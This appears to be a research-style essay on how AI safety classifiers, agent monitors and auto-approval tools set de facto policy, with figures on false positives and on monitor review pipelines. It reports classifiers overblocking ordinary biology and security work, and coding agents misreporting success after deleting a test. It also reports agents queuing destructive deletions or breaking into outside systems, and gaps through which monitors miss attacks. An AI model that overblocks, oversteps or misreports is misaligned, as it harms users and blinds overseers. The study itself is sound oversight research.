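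A better classifier can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more abuse, as in the case of the 48% figure. If the tool finds the same number of abusive images with 48% fewer flags, its precision rises by a factor of 1.9 (1 divided by 0.52). Moving a threshold, by contrast, normally reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Accuracy is easier to measure for images because a trained reviewer can usually tell whether one shows abuse by looking at it. A violence flag concerns possible future violence, and rereading the chat cannot show whether it will happen. OpenAI could still count how often its reviewers dismiss a flag, how often two reviewers disagree about a case, and how many referrals the police considered credible after looking into them.

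## Safety classifiers that block or restrict requests to AI models

Safety classifiers screen requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for dangerous content. When a request touches on biological, chemical or cyber attacks, software that relies on these classifiers usually blocks the answer without waiting for a person. By contrast, people at OpenAI read a flagged conversation about violence before anyone calls the police. A mistaken block can keep a virologist or a network defender from using the best available model for ordinary work, though it is unlikely to deprive anyone of their liberty.

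### From a request to a block

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a two-stage check. A fast classifier first assesses whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, the "safety reasoner", compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. Some first-stage classifiers use the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If a classifier predicts harmful content from them, the system pauses the answer partway, then resumes or blocks it after a further check.

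A false alarm at the first stage only delays the user briefly, so OpenAI can set a low threshold there and leave the finer distinctions to the slower model. OpenAI also trains the main model to refuse dangerous requests. It does this separately from training the classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's classifiers are small AI systems trained on examples that follow a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic described an early version of this method, called constitutional classifiers, in a 2025 paper. On its most capable public models, called Fable, the classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

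### What can follow a flag

| Consequence | Company | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, or an answer cut off partway | Both | Software |
| A weaker model answers | Anthropic | Software, unless the user turns this off; developers have to set it up themselves |
| Slower answers, with an option to retry on a weaker model | OpenAI | Software runs the checks; the user chooses whether to switch |
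| Stricter refusals, restricted access, suspension or a ban | OpenAI | Automated review and, "in certain cases", a person |
| A prompt to apply for trusted access, which can involve an identity check | OpenAI | OpenAI reviews the application |

Anthropic calls switching to a weaker model a fallback. Biology requests currently go from Fable to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. Claude tells the user about the switch and labels the answer. Software developers receive a normal response that is marked as a refusal and names the policy area.

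Flags can also affect later requests. OpenAI says on a help page for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, that many risky-looking requests in a short time can lead to extra checks on everything the account sends, even on unrelated subjects. The checks are temporary, but new flags extend them, so a security specialist could face them for as long as the work continues. Users can report a mistake, but doing so does not immediately lift the checks.

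### Cancer questions and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that users soon found basic questions about cancer went to Opus 4.8 instead. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" itself counted as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had thought it needed to be "overly conservative".

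A user in this position could accept the weaker model's answer, edit the question, or click a thumbs-down button. Developers could submit an appeal form. Anthropic said it used these reports to tune the classifiers, which helps later users more than the person waiting for an answer.

In August, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe allowed harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In testing, the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and lab results now get through, but requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

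Retraining a classifier, unlike raising its threshold, can reduce false positives without increasing the number of dangerous requests it misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests (dual-use means having both harmful and beneficial applications). But it gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version misses more than the old one.

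Anthropic defends the original launch by saying that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This defence is reasonable, because a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 in June was no worse off than in May, and everyone else got a better model sooner.

### What the published figures measure

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct blocks and mistakes together, and it doesn't show how they were distributed among users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security and the classifiers triggered in every one, the average could still be below 5%, but specialists in those fields could not use the model for their work.

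The 85% figure is not a false-positive rate either. In August it referred to all biology fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch page for the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The page also reports both "60% fewer false positives" in cybersecurity and about 60% fewer interventions per session. These two measures would be the same only if every earlier intervention had been a mistake. Some of the fall in interventions came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities.

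Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does this for biology and two other categories, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. Its help page doesn't give the rates, so a customer charged for a mistaken block can't tell how common such mistakes are.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested OpenAI's models with requests it thought they should refuse and requests it considered harmless. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the first kind, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

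Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology requests are dangerous and that these rates hold for all of them:

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | 999 | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 | 4,695 | 2% |

The newer system stops 17 more dangerous requests and about 3,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Many people would accept that ratio if each of the 17 answers would have brought someone much closer to a biological weapon. The real ratio could be quite different, because the share of dangerous requests is invented and SecureBio's harmless questions may be closer to the borderline than the harmless questions most people ask.

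### The written rule and the enforced rule

Anthropic has published both what it prohibits in cybersecurity and what its software blocks for Fable 5, so the gap between the two is easiest to see in that area.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
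| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging; responding to a security incident | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

Only requests in the first row are prohibited in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic also blocks those in the second row, much of the third and some of the fourth. It targets the second row in its own right. It calls the blocked requests in the third and fourth rows a "safety margin", which helps stop more dangerous requests from slipping through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company chose this broad block openly, so it is not hardening in the usual sense. But users cannot tell from the written categories whether a request in the third row will go through, because that depends on the classifier's score.

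The software did not always follow the categories either. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO in June that Fable 5 had sent his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to the weaker model. Anthropic's later list classes incident response as benign. These were one person's initial tests, so they don't show how often this happened.

The enforced rule can also differ between two people who ask the same question. OpenAI switches Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it assesses as higher-risk, and Astra then refuses most dual-use security requests it would otherwise allow. OpenAI's help page says a safety notice does not by itself mean the user broke a rule, so someone who receives one cannot infer from it what they did wrong, if anything.

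Within three weeks of Fable 5's release, a single visible failure led Anthropic to block more requests. Researchers at Amazon reported a way past the model's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws in its tests, and that the company regarded the bypass as minor. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

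That is Anthropic's account, and the government may have seen the risk differently. Still, the episode resembles OpenAI's change of referral criteria after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in that a publicised miss led the company to accept more false positives. Anthropic's false positives mostly affected programmers who had nothing to do with the report.

### How a safety framework makes a classifier compulsory

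Both companies have written policies that tie safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a rating of "High" or "Critical" in some area requires matching protections. In 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High for biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do serious harm, and the rating activated the safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first model rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening the protections. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same cybersecurity rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

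Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company tested Mythos 5.1, it found the model more capable in biology than Mythos 5 but still below the policy's next risk tier. It therefore kept the safeguards that restrict research biology.

An accountable body does adopt the classifier in these cases. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group receives an internal report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The commitment makes it harder for a sales team to have a block removed because customers dislike it. It also means a biologist's complaint, however justified, can lead to a narrower classifier but not to access to the model without one.

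The framework doesn't fix the threshold, however. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% in two months on a model whose capabilities had not changed. The public commitment is to adequate protection, and engineers can raise or lower the threshold users encounter by a large amount while still meeting that commitment.

### How researchers apply for access

Both companies offer vetted users looser restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to confirm that a flaw was real, a normal part of defensive work. With Daybreak Blue, the first tier of OpenAI's access programme for security work, it completed 92%. Even with this access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced requests, so the programme did not remove all the safeguards.

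Individuals can apply to OpenAI's programme by verifying their identity. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security expertise and planned work, and approval is not automatic. The terms vary by model. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, and that users who want fewer refusals need a separate approval called Daybreak Red.

Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI limits its life-science access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety controls and intended use. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations and a Cyber Verification Program for security work. Its pages are inconsistent about what the cyber program covers. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*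 says that Opus 5.5 is not available through it, while *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply for that model.

These programmes deal with a weakness of classifiers, which is that the text of a request may not show whether it came from a defender or an attacker. But they replace a judgement about the request with a judgement about the institution. A university with a biosafety office can satisfy the reviewers more easily than an independent researcher. Location matters too. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it made the model available only to a set of US organisations.

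### The case for automatic blocking and the objections

A model's answer reaches the user within seconds and cannot be taken back, so a human reviewer would have to read each risky request before the model replied. Anthropic screens every request to its Fable models, and even if it could hire enough reviewers, they would be reading many private medical questions.

Missing a dangerous request can do severe harm, which supports a very low threshold. Under the formula for weighing errors, if helping to build a biological weapon is a million times as bad as sending a harmless question to a weaker model, the classifier should act when the probability of harm is above about one in a million. Fallbacks strengthen this argument by making false positives less harmful, since the student with a question about cancer still gets an answer, and usually a good one.

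Classifiers also provide protection when the model's own training fails. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused one type of dangerous request. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused it. OpenAI then fixed the model itself, but without the test, the classifiers might have been the only protection against such requests.

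One objection is that this calculation overstates the harm of missing a single request. In its analysis of biological threats, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so it is less concerned about a classifier missing one answer. If so, the harm from one missed request is only a fraction of the harm from an attack, and the threshold for blocking should be higher. Tracking how an account behaves over time might then catch attackers with fewer false positives, but it requires companies to keep and analyse more of what their users write.

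Blocking also achieves less when the help is available elsewhere. Anthropic argues that if many public models can find a software flaw, defenders gain more than attackers from letting Fable find it too. The company gave this as a reason for not blocking all such work, although its safety margin still caught much of it until September.

Secrecy about safeguards is harder to judge. OpenAI leaves details out of its public account of its safeguards because they could help attackers, which is a good reason not to publish exact thresholds. Anthropic went further at Fable 5's launch and hid one set of interventions, on requests about developing advanced AI models, from the users they affected. It argued that visible safeguards have to be broader because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrow and make few mistakes. After a backlash, it made the interventions visible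 and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement Willison quotes. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that the company also warned the change would temporarily increase false positives.

Visible safeguards seem worth having even if they produce more false positives. A researcher who sees a block can report it or apply for access, as the biologists did in June. If the safeguard is hidden, the researcher may get a worse answer without knowing why, and then blame the model or rely on the answer. Anthropic would receive no complaint alerting it to the classifier's mistake.

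## Monitors that flag the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands and editing files on a company's computers. An agent monitor is a second AI system that checks what the agent does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the monitor usually reads both the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which the agent plans them.

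AI companies monitor the agents that write their software and help train their next models, because an agent with that much access could sabotage the work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that also tests AI companies' monitors, report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

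### From a transcript to a response

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the basic process. A monitor reads the transcript of an agent's session and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. At Anthropic, additional software processes the flags before human review, discarding some and summarising others.

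Anthropic's monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's staff review between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions. These small shares are not alarming in themselves, since most of what agents do is harmless. But the published figures do not show whether Anthropic's staff read about 50 because only that many deserve a person's attention or because they don't have time to read more.

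GovAI calls this offline monitoring, because the review happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it separately from blocking interventions, which stop an action before it runs. In one session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A blocking classifier stopped the commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An offline monitor would have found the commands only after they had destroyed the jobs.

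Offline review is better suited to harm that builds up slowly. An agent could weaken a safety test through forty small edits, each harmless on its own, and a monitor that reads the whole transcript might detect the pattern.

Delay limits what offline review can achieve. Anthropic says that people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days when a model is new. OpenAI has described a case in which its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A sudden rise in flags could make the delays far longer. Pistillo and colleagues point out that reviewers who read 50 transcripts a week would need about two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident. A company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

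### What a monitor's flag rate leaves out

GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but not how many get past the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

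An invented example shows how much the later stages matter. Suppose agents carry out 100 attacks.

| Stage | Share that passes | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The attack happens where the monitor is running | 80% | 80 |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 90% | 72 |
| The filters send the flag to a person | 50% | 36 |
| The reviewer recognises the attack and escalates it | 75% | 27 |

A company that published only the monitor's flag rate would report 90%, although the company caught only 27 of every 100 attacks. Raising the flag rate to 99% would increase the number caught to about 30. Removing the filters would double the number from 27 to 54 if reviewers stayed as careful, but nobody can read 100,000 flags a week carefully.

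The share of everyday transcripts that a monitor flags is also hard to interpret. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. Anthropic's monitor flags only 0.1% to 0.2% of transcripts. Anthropic's agents may behave better than those in Zhang's sample, its monitor may look for more serious problems, or the monitor may miss many problems.

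GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

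An outsider could calculate the 27% in the example from the figures for coverage, human review and escalation (80% × 45% × 75%). That figure would still be misleading if the synthetic attacks were easier to spot than real ones.

Coverage is incomplete at both companies. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors most of the settings in which its agents work. Agents may also get past a monitor that is running. AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports new vulnerabilities from a three-week test.

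### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

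The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This criticism is significant because Anthropic's case for low risk relies partly on catching harmful behaviour before it becomes catastrophic.

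Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the risk report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they did it before Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators closer access.

If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the next model could make that judgement outdated. Anthropic would then depend more on its monitors, and METR trusted that part of the argument less.

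### Coding tools in which a classifier approves actions

Companies that use AI agents made by others also have to decide who checks what the agents do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%.

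In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as an optional research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

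The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check by Anthropic's classifier. For riskier actions, such as running shell commands, the classifier's fast first stage decides whether to flag the action, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons through it and makes the final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user again.

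The second stage reduces false positives but increases misses. On 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct at those final rates. That is tolerable because after a mistaken block, the agent usually has to retry only once.

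### Why Anthropic stopped asking users

Users approve 97% of commands, but this may be because nearly all the commands are safe rather than because users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

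The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than people with a live database to protect. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

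Many users had already stopped approving each action. By June, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule to approve certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In this case, the rule that a person approves each action had weakened into a formality before Anthropic openly gave the decision to software.

Anthropic also made the change because agents get more done when they do not have to wait. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people.

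### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, who gave the agent deliberately ambiguous instructions for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old code branches. They found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic did.

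| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (March) | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (March) | 17% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (August) | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, before and after improvements (August) | 12%, then 7% |
| University test with ambiguous instructions | 81% |

The university researchers also found that auto mode blocked 19.8% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's own traffic. Their test covered only 253 actions, and some of the misses may have been file edits, which the classifier does not check. Still, the result fits a weakness Anthropic had identified. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the branches" may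 not want the agent to delete branches that colleagues are using.

The classifier probably checks routine commands better than a tired user does, but it is less reliable when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who want to approve each action now have to leave the default mode.

That affects companies' written policies too. Hightower (2026), in a newsletter on AI engineering, points out that a written control saying "the developer approves each action" stopped being true on 14 August for teams that had not locked in the old setting beforehand. The change required no decision from those companies. Anthropic gave its large business customers longer to review it, and administrators can choose a default for their whole organisation. But a smaller company could easily have kept a written policy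 that its software no longer followed.

### Where monitor flags could harden

Anthropic has publicly adopted one rule under which a flag determines the response. After discovering in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that staff who receive an urgent alert must either dismiss it quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

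Fixed responses make sense in an emergency. A monitor's severity grades would start to become policy if reviewers also relied on them alone in ordinary cases, pausing every agent graded "high" and ignoring every "low" without reading the transcript. This is an inference from how staff respond to defaults elsewhere, not a documented practice at an AI company.

The filters between the monitor and the reviewers are a more immediate concern. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human-review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The companies' own statements therefore show that they have tested these later stages less than the monitors, but it is only an inference that the filters discard serious cases or that Anthropic sets them to match its reviewers' workload. If Anthropic does set them this way, a technical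 setting partly determines which behaviour the company tolerates.

A lack of serious flags can also become evidence of safety. How much it proves depends on the chance that the whole process would have caught an incident. If that chance is *r* and there were *n* independent incidents, the probability of catching none is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If a company's process caught 27% of incidents, as in the earlier example, it would miss all of them 39% of the time when there were three. At a company whose process caught 90%, that would happen only 0.1% of the time. A clean record would therefore be strong evidence of few or no incidents at the second company, but weak evidence at the first.

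In a March outside review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) became more confident partly because weeks of use had passed without a major incident. The absence of incidents is reasonable evidence about harm that people would notice anyway, but much weaker evidence about quiet sabotage. Treating "no high-severity flags" as proof of safety would go further than METR did, and the risk that people will do so is still an inference.

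Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins shows how a search can miss something serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, which turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second search is far better evidence than the first, but it could still have missed an incident if the scan did not recognise the signs.

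Sometimes reviewers have no monitoring record to search. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, discusses an incident for which no such record existed. Separately, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting disabled both blocking and logging for eleven months, so no flags from those chats could reach a reviewer.

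Flags could also become less useful if a company used them to train its models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) names "Goodharting" as a risk in its monitoring of training, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. If a model were rewarded for avoiding flags, the number of flags could fall because the model had learned to behave better, or only because it had learned to avoid what the monitor recognises.

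In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that, according to the August report, Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. This is a related problem because monitors rely on such reasoning to understand what an agent is trying to do. It does not show that Anthropic rewarded models for avoiding its monitors' flags, which remains an inferred risk.

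## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In these cases, it was more common for someone in charge to change a setting that few other people could see than for staff to slowly stop thinking and let a number decide, which is the process the word "hardening" suggests. The clearest examples of drift without a decision are the Dutch grants officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's answer, the ICE officers who almost never departed from advice to detain, and the programmers who gave Claude Code standing permission for commands they were supposed to approve one by one.

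| Case | Who sets the threshold | Default | Cost of departing from it | Overrides recorded | Appeal | How practice moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | County department | Investigate high scores, not low ones | Written reasons and later review, for high scores | Yes, for high scores | In court, if the county seeks removal | Partly towards the score |
| Kentucky bail after 2011 | Legislature | Advice to release at low or moderate risk | A few words on the phone | The decision, but not the conversation | To a court | Towards the advice, then back |
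| ICE detention | Agency managers | Detention, for most people since 2017 | Written reasons; a supervisor may overrule | Yes, often with poor reasons | To an immigration judge, sometimes after months | Towards detention |
| Meta moderation | Company | Software removes the post | User must appeal | Reversals, by language in the EU | Yes, though software may decide it | Stricter in 2023, looser in 2025 |
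| OpenAI police referrals | Company | No referral | Deeper investigation by staff | Not disclosed | Against a ban; none described against a referral | Looser criteria since 2026 |
| Anthropic's safety classifiers | Company, under its safety policy | Block, or a weaker model answers | User must reword, complain or apply for access | Not published | Feedback forms, with no quick remedy | Strict at launch, mostly looser since |
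| Anthropic's agent monitor | Company | Most flags never reach a person | Unknown | Not published | Does not apply | No evidence either way |

In the public agencies, an official departs from the default by making a different decision. On Meta's platforms and in Anthropic's models, the software has usually acted already, so the user has to get the decision changed.

### Causes of hardening and the evidence for them

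Evidence is causal when researchers compared similar cases that differed in the suspected cause. It is descriptive when they only observed the suspected cause and the outcome together, and inferred when nobody has observed the link directly.

The best causal evidence is that changing the recommendation attached to a score affects decisions. Kentucky's judges granted lenient bail more often once the same scores came with advice to release. ICE's releases fell by half when the agency removed such advice, although its flight-risk scoring changed at the same time. Clerical errors also help isolate the effect of a recommendation, because a miscalculation reflects nothing about the offender. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that mistakenly high or low recommendations still changed sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland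 in which judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly short for violent offences but to discount those that were mistakenly long.

Staff can also cause the edits. According to *The Human Factor*, ICE's tool began as an attempt to nudge officers towards less detention, and anyone who disagreed with it had to type an explanation. Officers objected more to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, and the Obama administration kept editing the tool to reduce their objections. In its published version, *The Human Factor* finds that a wider gap between the rates of dissent from low-risk and high-risk ratings led to more punitive scoring in later versions of the tool. This evidence is mostly descriptive, but it shows another way to misread a falling override rate, since the tool may have been changed to match staff views. Officers adjusted too, with dissent falling from 30% to just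 over 15% in the year after the 2012 election while the version in use stayed the same.

Elections help to test whether blame matters, because a recommendation contains the same information in an election month as in any other. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. This is good causal evidence that public scrutiny changes how judges respond to a score. But the judges may have wanted to look tough, and might have detained the same people without any recommendation. It is therefore still an inference that judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame, though the pretrial officers who described a fear of blame to Riley give it some support.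 Pretrial misconduct hardly changed around the elections, so following the advice more closely seems to have done little for public safety.

The causal evidence on unequal effort comes from the experiment with emissions tables, where people let slightly more wrong figures through when they had to type a correction. The evidence from the agencies is only descriptive. Allegheny attached a label, a default and an approval step to the same high scores, so nobody can tell how much the extra work contributed. Kentucky's recommendation changed decisions even though judges could override it in a few words, so a recommendation can have an effect without a large difference in effort.

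The evidence on workload is descriptive and mixed. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on, and approving a command took less effort than checking it. But when Allegheny's screeners were short of staff in 2017, they neglected the tool, which was an extra step to run, and sorted reports by hand. Overworked people seem to do whatever is quickest, so a heavy workload would increase a score's influence only if the score takes effect when they do nothing.

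Descriptive evidence also suggests that visible failures lead companies to change their policies. OpenAI loosened its referral criteria after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and Anthropic blocked more harmless coding work after Amazon's researchers reported a way past its safeguards. The timing and the companies' own statements link each change to the event before it, though OpenAI had begun its revision before the shooting. Nobody has compared these companies with similar ones that had no public failure.

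Legal duties are easier to trace because they are in writing. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report that meets its definition of abuse, and a federal official told Arkansas that Medicaid would not approve a method based on professional discretion. European law, by contrast, restricts decisions made without human involvement. This evidence is descriptive but hard to doubt. However, when a statute makes a score binding, an accountable body has adopted the rule, so the score is not a de facto policy.

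### Scores that lost influence

Allegheny's screeners often set aside faulty scores, drawing on the families' original records and on experience from before the tool existed. People who have both can evidently use a score without always following it.

By early 2016, Kentucky's judges had gone more than halfway back to their old habits. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges changed their sentences when they began using a risk assessment, then came to rely on it less. Kentucky's reversal could reflect its switch to a different tool in 2013, but the similar pattern in a second state, at a different stage of the criminal process, makes habit a more likely explanation. Within Kentucky, rural areas responded more strongly to the law. Before it, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained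 than urban and suburban ones. That gap closed and then reversed.

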